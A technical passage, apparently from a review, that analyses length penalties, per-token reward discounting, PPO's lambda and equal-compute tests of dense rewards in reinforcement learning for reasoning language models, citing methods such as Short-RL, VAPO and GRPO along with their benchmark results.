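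### Waiting until the model is accurate

Short-RL, a method by Yuan and colleagues, combines a threshold with a delay. It applies the Kimi penalty only to right answers that exceed the shortest right answer by more than a set number of tokens (200 in the logic experiments). It also turns the penalty off whenever accuracy on the current batch is more than five points below the best so far.

On logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B reached 93% accuracy with Short-RL, and its final responses averaged 535 tokens, compared with 79% and 2,632 tokens when it was trained without a length term. In three maths settings, accuracy stayed within two points of ordinary training, and the average response during training was 11% to 33% shorter. Removing the 200-token allowance or leaving the penalty on throughout shortened responses further but lowered accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues added the original Kimi penalty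 only after ordinary training, as the Kimi team had done, the model reached 82% on the puzzles with 763 tokens.

Dai and colleagues apply the penalty only to the most accurate fifth of the groups in each batch and train the rest on the outcome reward alone. Their Qwen3-8B model stayed stable for 100 steps and averaged 83.4% with 53% of the original tokens, compared with 82.3% for plain GRPO. In their runs, chains also collapsed quickly when the training questions were too easy, which would be expected if groups with only correct answers cause the collapse. Chen and colleagues tested the same method and found it slightly worse than plain GRPO on Qwen3-8B (79.9% against 80.9%) and clearly worse on Qwen3-1.7B (61.9% against 66.1%).

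Other methods adjust the weight of the penalty. *Thinking Fast and Right* (Su and Cardie, 2025) reports that a weight based on accuracy avoided the collapse caused by a fixed weight and more than halved the number of tokens. *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues) treats length as a constraint, as *LACONIC* does.

*LEAD* changes the target length as well as the weight on length. Each question's target is the average length of its right answers, and a response loses reward for being shorter or longer than that, so the shortest right answer no longer automatically gets the most reward. If no answer is right, the target becomes the maximum length and the longest response gets the most reward. The cosine reward had a similar effect, which led a model to pad its chains of thought. Wei and colleagues accept this risk because the weight on length falls from about 0.5 to 0.07 during training. The 1.5-billion-parameter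 model averaged 52.9% over three runs, slightly above its score of 51.9% before training. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained once, fell from 68.2% to 65.2% while its responses became a third shorter.

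## Discounting the reward for each token of delay

A length penalty subtracts from the reward of a long response. Discounting instead multiplies the reward by a factor slightly below 1 for each token, so a right answer earns less the more tokens the model takes to reach it, and a wrong answer that earns 0 still earns 0. Discounting is routine in other areas of reinforcement learning, but according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, nearly all programs for training language models set the factor to 1, which turns discounting off, and few researchers have tried other values.

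### Two places to apply the discount

The simplest way to discount is to multiply the outcome reward by $\gamma^K$ before computing advantages, where $K$ is the number of tokens in the chain. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.61 after 5,000. This favours shorter correct responses, but it doesn't identify which tokens mattered, because every token in a response still gets the same credit.

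The other way is to discount within the response, so that later tokens, which are closer to the reward, receive more credit. Token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens gets the return $\gamma^{T-t}R$, where $R$ is the outcome reward. The last token of either response gets the full reward of 1, while the opening tokens get about 0.90 in the short response and 0.61 in the long one.

The exact gradient of the discounted score multiplies each token's return by a further $\gamma^t$. Since $\gamma^t \times \gamma^{T-t} = \gamma^T$, this gives every token equal credit again. Most reinforcement learning programs leave out the further $\gamma^t$, so when they discount within a response, they aren't quite maximising the discounted score.

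Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, tried to add this kind of decay to GRPO. They started from a formula in PPO that passes each change in predicted value back to earlier tokens with a shrinking weight $\lambda^l$, where $l$ is the distance in tokens. GRPO has no value predictions, so they put the response's ordinary advantage $A$ in place of every change. Before clipping, token $t$ then gets

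$$A\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}).$$

With $\lambda = 0.99$, the last token gets $A$, the 100th from the end gets about $63A$, and tokens much further back get nearly $100A$. The substitution therefore gives the end of the response the least weight, the opposite of what was intended. A simplified version of the method does give the opening tokens the lowest weight. Parthasarathi and colleagues report that all their variants beat GRPO, with an average gain of more than 3 points across five maths benchmarks. The gain probably doesn't come from giving later tokens more credit, since opposite weightings both helped and both are almost uniform across a chain of several thousand tokens.

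### The most accurate policy first, then the shortest

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical argument for multiplying the outcome reward by the discount. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability $p$, and its successful responses have an average length of $L$. For $\gamma$ close to 1, its discounted score is

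$$J_\gamma \approx p\,\big[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big].$$

The error in this approximation is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)(H-2)(1-\gamma)^2$, where $H$ is the length limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, this bound is under 0.001 for $\gamma = 0.99999$ but about 0.08 for $\gamma = 0.9999$.

When the discount is close enough to 1, the length term is too small to outweigh a difference in accuracy between two policies, so it only decides between equally accurate ones, favouring the one with shorter successful responses. A policy that stays optimal for every discount sufficiently close to 1 is called *Blackwell optimal*. Ayoub and colleagues prove that such a policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses.

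The proof requires a length limit and a verifier that returns exactly 0 or 1. The 0 matters because a discount shrinks penalties as well as rewards. If a wrong answer earned −1, as it does in DAPO, a model that was likely to fail could improve its discounted score by writing more.

To show that a sufficient discount exists, Ayoub and colleagues also assume finitely many policies. The difference between two policies' scores is a polynomial in $\gamma$, which crosses zero only a limited number of times. Once $\gamma$ is above the last crossing for every pair of policies, the ranking no longer changes.

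Training adjusts continuous weights, so it searches infinitely many policies. Ayoub and colleagues instead consider the model as they deploy it, always choosing the most probable token, which leaves finitely many possible behaviours. But GRPO trains the model while it samples tokens at random, and the policy that performs best when sampling isn't necessarily the best when it always picks the most probable token.

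Their explicit bound on the required discount doesn't help in choosing a discount either, because it depends on the number of possible states, and in a language model every distinct sequence of tokens is a state. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10 billion two-token sequences, and with that many states the bound guarantees the result only for discounts within $10^{-10^{20}}$ of 1.

### The break-even discount

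Suppose a model can use a long method that is right 80% of the time and takes 5,000 tokens, or a short one that is right 70% of the time and takes 1,000. The discounted score of each is its accuracy times $\gamma$ raised to its length:

| Discount | Long method (80%) | Short method (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 0.99999 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

At 0.9999, training favours the less accurate method. The two break even when

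$$0.8\,\gamma^{5000} = 0.7\,\gamma^{1000}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.8}\right)^{1/4000} \approx 0.99997.$$

Only discounts above this value preserve accuracy. If the short method were right 79% of the time, the discount would have to exceed 0.999997. With a discount of 0.9999, a method that is right 68% of the time beats a perfect method that takes 4,000 more tokens.

The break-even discount depends on the ratio of the two accuracies, not their difference. On a hard question where the extra 4,000 tokens raise accuracy from 5% to 10%, it is about 0.9998, so the long method wins at 0.9999. Discounting is therefore less likely to rule out long chains when they multiply a small chance of success.

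The choice between two methods is also simpler than the one a real model faces. Suppose accuracy rises smoothly with length, from 70% at 1,000 tokens to a peak of 80% at 5,000:

$$p(L) = 0.8 - 0.1\left(\frac{5000-L}{4000}\right)^2.$$

Near the peak, cutting a few tokens barely lowers accuracy but still raises the discounted reward. The best length is therefore below 5,000 tokens for every discount under 1. At a discount of 0.99999, the best response is about 640 tokens shorter and a quarter of a point less accurate. That may be worthwhile, but it contradicts the claim by Ayoub and colleagues that length can fall to some threshold without any loss of accuracy. Their claim relies on a finite set of policies with a gap between the best and the next best.

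### Discounting only the reasoning tokens

The training recipe multiplies the correctness reward by $\gamma^K$ and adds an undiscounted reward for correct formatting. $K$ counts only the tokens between the tags that mark the reasoning. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the entire response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 point, because the model sometimes left out tags that the verifier needed or dropped zeros from long numbers.

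They add a KL penalty toward a reference model that they regularly replace with the latest version of the model being trained. The penalty slows the change in behaviour, since a model that shortens its responses too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. They lower the discount factor from 1 until training accuracy starts to fall below that of an undiscounted run, then keep the lowest value that doesn't measurably reduce accuracy.

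The table shows accuracy and average response length in tokens:

| Model | Test | Without discount | With discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 91.1%, 218 | 91.1%, 170 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 64.8%, 491 | 64.6%, 385 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 80.9%, 125 | 81.1%, 109 |
| Llama-3-8B | MATH | 24.5%, 328 | 24.8%, 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0%, 1,134 | 61.0%, 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0%, 1,264 | 19.3%, 800 |
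| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5%, 554 | 29.9%, 318 |
| Phi-4 | OlympiadBench | 36.9%, 1,060 | 35.7%, 708 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0%, 737 | 59.5%, 582 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0%, 891 | 10.7%, 700 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Minerva | 27.2%, 522 | 27.4%, 437 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | OlympiadBench | 35.1%, 798 | 34.8%, 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy mostly stayed level. The GSM8K and MATH results are the most reliable because they average three training runs per model. The large gains on AMC 2023 come from only 40 questions. Both models lost a little accuracy on OlympiadBench, which is much bigger.

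The experiments show that a harmless discount exists for these models, but they are a weak test of the theory. Ayoub and colleagues chose each discount because it preserved training accuracy, and they don't report the values. They also sometimes gave the discounted runs more responses per question to make up for the shorter text, which may have helped accuracy. The longest average response was under 1,300 tokens, while current reasoning models often write ten times as much. In a separate test on GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B, stronger discounts made responses shorter but could lower accuracy, as the break-even calculation predicts.

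When every answer in a group is right, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the effect of a milder discount, as it does with a milder length penalty. Two right answers of 1,000 and 5,000 tokens get advantages of +1 and −1 whether the discount factor is 0.9999 or 0.99999. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) avoids this by subtracting the mean without dividing, which gives advantages of ±0.15 at 0.9999 and ±0.02 at 0.99999.

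They also object that a single discount puts the same pressure on easy and hard questions. Their model instead begins each response by choosing one of three modes. A right answer of $L$ tokens earns $1.3\,\gamma_1^L$ in the quickest mode, $1.2\,\gamma_2^L$ in a brief mode and a flat 1 in the long mode. With $\gamma_1$ about 0.99984 and $\gamma_2$ about 0.99994, the quickest mode gives the highest reward up to 800 tokens, the brief mode up to 3,000, and the long mode after that. Answers that exceed the limit of a shorter mode count as wrong. Over three training runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH-500 shortened from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, and its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%.

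### A fixed cost per token also charges failures

Ayoub and colleagues say that a small fixed cost per token is equivalent to discounting. Their own formula shows that it isn't, at least when some responses fail. Write $L_r$ for the average length of right responses and $L_w$ for that of wrong ones. With a cost of $c$ per token, the two average scores are

$$\text{discount:}\;\; p - (1-\gamma)\,p\,L_r \qquad\qquad \text{cost:}\;\; p - c\,\big[p\,L_r + (1-p)\,L_w\big].$$

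(The discount formula is again an approximation for $\gamma$ close to 1.) Even if $c = 1-\gamma$, the cost formula has an extra term for failed responses. The two formulas agree when every attempt eventually succeeds, as in the classic shortest-path problem, from which Ayoub and colleagues take the equivalence. The formulas can differ for a reasoning model because it can finish with a wrong answer.

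Suppose a question takes 5,000 tokens to attempt and the model succeeds 10% of the time. With a discount of 0.9999 per token, an attempt scores 0.06 on average, and giving up at once scores 0. With a penalty of $c = 0.0001$ per token instead, the attempt scores $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$ on average, so the model does better by giving up. An attempt is worthwhile under the penalty only if its chance of success exceeds $c$ times its length, while under the discount it is worthwhile if it has any chance of success.

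In an appendix, Fatemi and colleagues warn that a per-token penalty can trap training in a state where the model stops early to save tokens instead of solving the problem. The penalty must also be large enough to influence the model without outweighing the reward for a correct answer, and they doubt that one value can do this for problems that need solutions of very different lengths.

The difference persists even when the cost and the discount are both tiny. Suppose two policies are equally accurate and equally long when they succeed, but one fails after 2,000 tokens and the other after 30,000. A small cost favours the first, while discounting scores them equally. So the theorem by Ayoub and colleagues doesn't apply unchanged to per-token costs. A small enough cost still puts accuracy first, but among the most accurate policies it minimises the average length of all responses, including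 failed ones.

A per-token penalty can have an advantage over a discount because it also applies to wrong responses, which can contain much of the text. When Fatemi and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2024, its 72 right responses averaged 7,462 tokens and its 168 wrong ones averaged 14,269. About 82% of the tokens were therefore in wrong responses, which a discount would not penalize for length. Training with a discount may still shorten them indirectly.

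Length penalties that apply only to correct answers, such as Arora and Zanette's, are closer to discounting than a penalty on every answer is, because discounting also doesn't penalize wrong answers for their length.

According to Fatemi and colleagues, discounting has the drawback of shortening the model's effective horizon, the distance over which a reward still matters. A reward keeps 37% of its value after about $1/(1-\gamma)$ tokens, which is 10,000 tokens at $\gamma = 0.9999$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If a solution needs a chain much longer than that, its success may have little effect on training. SHAPE, by Ai and colleagues, has less of this problem because it applies its length-dependent discount to the progress reward but not to the outcome reward.

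### A separate discount for each reward

The right horizon depends on what the reward is for. Yeo, Tong and colleagues had two rewards with very different needs: their cosine reward for the final answer, and a penalty of 0.05 for every repeated token. They changed PPO so that each reward $m$ had its own discount $\gamma_m$:

$$A_t = \sum_{l}\sum_m \gamma_m^{\,l}\, r_{m,t+l} - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_{m,t+l}$ is the amount of reward $m$ that arrives $l$ tokens later, and $V(s_t)$ is the predicted return.

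Suppose a response ends with 200 repeated tokens. Without a discount, their penalties lower the return of every earlier token by 10, including tokens in good reasoning. With a discount of 0.99, the return of the first repeated token falls by 4.3, but the return of a token 500 positions earlier falls by only 0.03. The penalty therefore falls mainly on the text where the repetition began.

Yeo, Tong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with six combinations:

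| Discount on correctness | Discount on repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5% | 2.1% | 19.5% | 30.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
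| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

Discounting the repetition penalty at 0.999 raised the average over the four tests by about one point. At 0.99 the average was slightly lower than with no discount, so the evidence for a local penalty is weaker than the argument for it. Discounting the correctness reward did much more damage. At 0.999 the model averaged about the same as before training, and at 0.99 it was more than four points worse.

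With a lower discount factor on the correctness reward, the model wrote "alternatively" more often and quickly dropped any approach that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. Yeo, Tong and colleagues suggest that the reward reached only the last few tokens before a right answer, so the intermediate steps that made the answer possible received too little credit.

The discounted reward also encourages this impatience. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, the reward for a right answer is multiplied by about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ if the answer is 2,000 tokens away, and by 0.13 if it is 200 tokens away. A new idea with a 1% chance of giving the answer within 200 tokens therefore has a far higher expected reward than a sound approach that is certain to give it after 2,000. The cosine reward makes this worse because it penalizes wrong answers, and the model can reduce the penalty by delaying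 its answer.

### How λ weakens the signal to early tokens

PPO has another decay factor, $\lambda$ (lambda), which applies to changes in the predicted value instead of to the reward. Let $V(s_t)$ be the value network's prediction just before token $t$. With no discount and a reward only at the end, token $t$ changes the prediction by

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

and for the last token, $\delta_T = R - V(s_T)$. PPO's estimate of the advantage is

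$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}\,\delta_T.$$

If $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R - V(s_t)$, which uses the true outcome but is noisy. If $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate change $\delta_t$ remains, which is much less noisy but relies entirely on the network. For values in between, the true outcome enters a token's advantage with a weight of $\lambda^{T-t}$. At the common default of 0.95, this weight is 0.006 for a token 100 positions before the end and below $10^{-22}$ for a token 1,000 positions before the end.

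An accurate value network would compensate for this, because a good step would raise its prediction immediately. But Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's value network could barely identify the best next step. Early tokens in a long chain then get almost no signal from the outcome and a poor one from the network. The network's training also suffers, because its target is $V(s_t) + A_t$, which at a low $\lambda$ consists mostly of its own predictions.

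Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) saw this in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with standard PPO. Its responses quickly became much shorter and its accuracy fell. Part of the cause was how the value network was initialised. Developers often start it from a reward model trained to score finished responses, which tends to give unfinished text a low score. The network's predictions therefore rose as the response went on, whatever the model wrote. This gave the earliest tokens the highest advantages and favoured short responses.

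Their method, VC-PPO, first trains the value network on responses from a fixed model. It then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the network's targets and a lower value for the policy's advantages. With the network's value fixed at 1, they varied the policy's:

| Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

Standard PPO scored 5.6% and GRPO 35.8%. A policy $\lambda$ of 0.95 worked well even though it gives the final reward almost no direct weight for nearly all tokens in a long chain. So a low $\lambda$ for the policy does little harm if the value network learns from true outcomes.

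*VAPO* (2025), from the same ByteDance group, adapts the policy's $\lambda$ to the response's length $l$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\, l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. With the same base model, the full method scored 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 45% without the length-adaptive formula and 33% without separate values of $\lambda$ for the network and the policy.

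Even with this formula, the outcome signal barely reaches the first tokens. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) shows that the outcome's weight for the first token is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any response length, which is about two in a billion with VAPO's $\alpha$ of 0.05. The benefit more likely comes from the wider window over which the estimate adds up changes in value. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.95, the window is about 20 tokens, while VAPO's covers about 5% of the response, or 500 tokens out of 10,000.

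Later work lets more of the outcome signal reach early tokens. In the experiments in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99 fitted the training questions fastest, but accuracy on other questions then declined. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The adaptive formula with $\alpha = 0.4$, which gives the first token about 8% of the outcome signal, worked best. *Le Critique* (2026) uses 0.999888, which gives the first token of an 8,192-token response 40% of the signal. It warns that researchers can easily miss this narrow range just below 1. DeepSeek, for example, compared only 0.95 and 1 when it tested PPO against GRPO.

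Fatemi and colleagues recommend lowering $\lambda$ instead of $\gamma$ to shorten responses, because PPO's average loss then favours short responses when the reward is positive. But this effect comes from the same division by length that they use to explain why responses grow. With an accurate value network, later changes in value average out to zero, so $\lambda$ affects only the noise in the advantage and is not a dependable way to penalize length.

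The best value of $\lambda$ depends mainly on how accurate the value network is. *TPPO* (2026) notes that if the values are exact, even $\lambda = 0$ gives each token its true advantage. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) reports that training with $\lambda = 0$ needs far fewer samples, but works only if the value function is accurate enough.

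## Whether dense rewards repay their compute

An accurate value for every prefix would solve much of the credit assignment problem, but estimating values takes compute. Papers on dense rewards often compare methods after the same number of updates, which leaves out the compute used to sample any text needed only to calculate the reward.

Suppose a program cuts each response at five evenly spaced points and samples four continuations from each. A continuation is on average half as long as the response, so the 20 continuations contain ten times as much text as the response itself. In general, with $C$ cuts and $k$ continuations per cut, the program generates

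$$1 + \frac{Ck}{2}$$

times as much text as GRPO does for the same update. If it cuts at fixed intervals, such as every 100 tokens, $C$ grows with the response and the cost rises roughly with the square of the length. GRPO could spend the same tokens on new responses and more updates.

### Equal updates, equal tokens, equal time

In November 2026, Singh and colleagues tested the effect of this in 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They expected small differences, so before each study they wrote down their hypotheses, main comparisons and the size of difference they would treat as negligible. They kept these plans in their own files instead of a public registry. Runs with the same seed used the same evaluation samples, which reduces noise in the comparisons.

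Most of the tests of dense rewards used Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths problems, with eight responses to each of eight questions per update. The dense reward used the same five cuts and four continuations as the example above, and added each segment's change in value to the ordinary advantage. Each run had a budget of 12.25 million generated tokens, including continuations. Training with the dense reward used 91% of its tokens on continuations, so it made 50 updates, while GRPO made 584.

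The dense reward led by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates, but trailed by 14.3 points after the same number of tokens.

GPU time is another reasonable measure of compute. A program can generate continuations in large batches and never trains on them, so a continuation token takes less time than a token in an ordinary response. The dense-reward runs used up their tokens in 0.14 hours on an H200 GPU, compared with 0.43 hours for GRPO. When Singh and colleagues stopped GRPO after 0.14 hours, GRPO was still 7.8 points ahead of the dense reward.

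They then repeated the comparison on twelve new seeds with fewer continuations. The last three columns show the dense reward's accuracy minus GRPO's, in points:

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens | Updates | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

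Per update, one continuation per cut worked about as well as four. A value estimated from one continuation is very noisy, but with four per cut, the randomness of the continuations accounted for only 4% of the update's average squared size. Estimating values more precisely is therefore not worth the extra tokens in this setting.

### Why the 14-point gap overstates the loss

At the start of training, 73% of responses hit the 380-token limit. Every run learned, among other things, to finish within the limit, and GRPO had far more updates to learn this. With a limit of 768 tokens, which only 20% of responses hit at first, the gap at equal tokens shrank to 6.6 points.

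The learning rate also favoured GRPO. Every method used the same rate, so a method with a twelfth as many updates changed the model much less. Singh and colleagues chose a low rate because higher ones damaged training, but they didn't tune it separately for the dense reward. In a pilot with three seeds, taking four update steps on each batch instead of one raised the dense reward's accuracy by 7.7 points, to 33.7%, and lowered GRPO's by 5.9 points, to 34.9%. Too few updates caused much of the gap, although GRPO with one step per batch still had the highest accuracy of the four combinations, at 40.8%.

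A fairer test gave every method at least as much training time as GRPO needed to use up its token budget, which was 1.29 hours on an A100 GPU. It used the 768-token limit and eight seeds. One of the four variants borrowed VinePPO's advantage, which is the change in value alone, and took four update steps per batch. Another also trained on its continuations instead of discarding them. The figures are again differences from GRPO in points:

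| Variant | Equal tokens | Equal time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −6.6 | −3.3 |
| One continuation per cut | −4.2 | −1.1 |
| VinePPO-style, four continuations | −3.0 | −1.1 |
| Two continuations, also trained on | −4.6 | −5.2 |

None of the variants beat GRPO, but two came close. The variant with one continuation per cut may have tied with GRPO, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.8 to +0.5. It took about 25% longer to reach GRPO's accuracy. Training on the continuations did worst because each update took 45 seconds, compared with 6 for GRPO.

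The VinePPO-style variant improved fastest at first and then levelled off. If the comparison had ended after 0.52 hours, when that variant used up its token budget, the result would have looked like a tie. A dense reward can therefore seem worth its compute just because the experiment was short.

These results don't refute VinePPO's published time savings. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured those savings against PPO, starting from models already fine-tuned on the task. Singh and colleagues adapted VinePPO to their own recipe instead of reproducing it.

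### Predicting values instead of sampling them

Singh and colleagues also tried a predictor that needs no continuations. It is a linear model that predicts the chance of success from the language model's internal activations at a prefix. They refit it on earlier responses at every update.

When the program credited each segment with the change in predicted value, the model finished 0.4 points behind GRPO at equal tokens, a difference too small to distinguish from zero over 24 seeds. When it instead subtracted the predicted value from the final reward, as PPO does, the model finished 0.7 points ahead of GRPO. But fitting the predictor increased training time by almost a quarter, and at equal training time the first version trailed GRPO by 1.2 points and the second by 0.7.

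The predictor was weak and explained only about a quarter of the variation in the values, with an average squared error of 0.057 against a variance of 0.076. Estimates from four sampled continuations had an error of 0.010. A better predictor might help more, though it would probably also need more compute.

Another three-seed pilot used a 7-billion-parameter process reward model to score the steps. When these scores were the whole reward, the model being trained stopped boxing its answers and its accuracy fell to 4.3%, compared with 40.8% for GRPO. Adding the outcome reward didn't help (4.0%). When the scores were used only as a baseline subtracted from the outcome reward, accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of GRPO's, so the scorer's extra compute brought no benefit.

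### What gradient tests can and can't predict

Training runs are expensive, so researchers sometimes test a reward on a fixed batch first. They compute the update the reward would produce and compare it with an estimate of the accuracy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise accuracy fastest.

Singh and colleagues ran a version of this test that isolates what a dense reward adds. GRPO's update is a weighted sum of vectors $q_i$, one per response. Each $q_i$ is the sum of the log-probability gradients of the response's tokens, and its weight is the response's advantage. A dense reward can produce an update with a component that no weighting of these vectors can produce. The *alignment* test keeps only this component of the update and the corresponding component of the estimated accuracy gradient, then computes the cosine of the angle between them.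 A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The dense reward's alignment averaged 0.84 on four batches. The average fell to −0.01 when the researchers shuffled the credits within each response, so the test detects whether the credit is on the right segments.

But the reward with 0.84 alignment didn't beat GRPO in training. In separate runs with a higher learning rate and 32 updates, GRPO raised accuracy by 5.6 points. Singh and colleagues multiplied the dense credit by a weight before adding it to the advantage. At weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, average accuracy over 14 seeds was within half a point of GRPO's, and statistical tests ruled out a difference of more than 3 points. At a weight of 5, the model finished 12.4 points behind GRPO.

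Singh and colleagues checked two high-weight runs during training and found that alignment never fell below 0.97, even though accuracy in one dropped from 25% to 12%. Policy entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, and the model moved about 30 times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as it did at a low weight. They suggest that the model over-optimised the reward by moving too far in a direction that was good for small steps. At a weight of 4, shuffled credits did 7.4 points less damage than the real ones over five seeds. This fits their explanation, because a consistent push accumulates over many updates while random pushes tend to cancel.

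Those cosines are weaker evidence against a wrong direction than they seem, though, because the gradient estimate came from the same kind of continuations as the reward, with the same 200-token limit. If a promising prefix needed 250 more tokens to reach the answer, both would score it near zero, and the alignment would stay high. Agreement between two independent samples of the estimate doesn't rule out an error that both share.

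A second test, *efficiency*, also accounts for noise. If $u$ is the update and $h$ the estimated gradient, it computes

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[u\cdot h]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|u\|^2}.$$

If $a$ is the average of $u \cdot h$ and $b$ is the average of $\|u\|^2$, a step of size $\eta$ improves accuracy by about $\eta a - \tfrac{L}{2}\eta^2 b$, where $L$ reflects how quickly the gradient changes. The best step size is $a/(Lb)$, which improves accuracy by about $a^2/(2Lb)$. This improvement is proportional to the efficiency.

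With four continuations per cut, the dense reward was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. The test ranked one, two and four continuations by efficiency per token in the same order as training did. This is weak evidence for the test, because the three were almost equally efficient per update, so counting their tokens would have produced the same order.

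The test was less reliable about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues assumed that a reward with a per-token efficiency of 0.45 would reach the accuracy that GRPO reaches with 45% of the tokens. For all five rewards they checked, including the two predictors, this overestimated accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average. The predictors should have led GRPO by 2.0 and 0.9 points, but led by 0.2 and 0.0. The test describes one ideally sized step from the untrained model, while training takes hundreds of steps with an optimiser that rescales them. It can rule out a reward that uses far too much compute, but it can't confirm a gain of one or two points.

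### Spending compute on the choice of questions

A program can try to avoid groups of answers that are all right or all wrong by predicting which questions the model will sometimes solve. For each update, Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate questions and predicted the model's success rate on each with the same kind of linear predictor. They trained on the six questions with predictions closest to 50%, plus two chosen at random. The prediction step takes one pass over the candidates and generates no text.

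At equal tokens, the method gained 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B (54 seeds) and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B (60 seeds). At equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The gains also held on GSM8K and on 1,543 maths problems that no earlier study had used for testing. Choosing eight of the same 24 candidates at random gave no clear gain, so the benefit came from how the method chose them. DAPO's method of discarding silent groups lost 1.8 points at equal tokens because the discarded text counted towards the token total.

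The other four models showed no significant gain on the same questions. Selection reduced the share of silent groups by at least 8 percentage points for every model, so this reduction alone does not explain why only two improved. Selection helped when the model was likely to fail the average candidate, so that choosing questions near 50% meant choosing easier ones. Singh and colleagues formed this rule after seeing some results, then tested it with six predictions made in advance. Five were correct, but four of those were predictions of no gain, which was the more common outcome. The incorrect prediction was a gain on Llama-3.2-1B.

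Selecting questions mostly sped up training. Models trained on selected questions reached GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens, but when Qwen3-0.6B trained for twice as long, its lead over GRPO shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5.

GRPO did about as well as question selection when its learning rate was raised. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the rate raised GRPO's accuracy by 1.9 points, which made it level with question selection. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a constant doubled rate lowered accuracy by about three points, but a rate that started at double and decayed to zero brought GRPO within half a point of question selection.

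This helps in judging the gains reported elsewhere. MRT's advantage over GRPO was about one point, and VPPO's was 1.4 to 1.9 points. Gains that small could disappear against a baseline with a better learning rate. Most of the larger improvements, such as the 8 to 17 points for search agents rewarded for information gain, are probably too large to be explained this way.

Compute can also go into training before reinforcement learning starts. Working with tiny models on generated arithmetic problems, Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed budget between reinforcement learning and *mid-training*, which is further next-token training on solved problems of a similar kind. They counted each token of a reinforcement learning response as 5/3 mid-training tokens. On the hardest problems, a mixture of the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. They also found that reinforcement learning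 extended what a model could solve only when the training problems were slightly too hard for it.

### Where the result doesn't apply

The equal-compute experiments tested dense rewards only on Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters. Singh and colleagues also did 43 dense-reward runs on a 7-billion-parameter model at equal updates, and no setting beat GRPO on average. This is some evidence against these rewards at that size, though each setting had at most five seeds. It is only weak evidence about much larger models.

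Responses were at most 768 tokens long, while current reasoning models often write thousands. Longer chains could change the result in either direction. A single advantage applied to every token is noisier over 10,000 tokens than over 500, so better credit assignment could help more. But longer chains also take more compute, because continuations from early in the chain are longer and a chain cut in more places needs more continuations.

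Forcing short answers avoids most of this extra compute. With eight cuts, eight answers per cut and at most 16 tokens per answer, SHAPE generates up to 1,024 extra tokens per response, and its smallest models' test responses averaged about 4,000 tokens. The extra text is about a quarter as long as the response, whereas the continuations in the main experiment were ten times as long. SHAPE also shortens responses, which saves compute during training. Its lead of 2.6 to 3.8 points over GRPO could well hold in a comparison at equal compute, though a tuned learning rate might reduce it.

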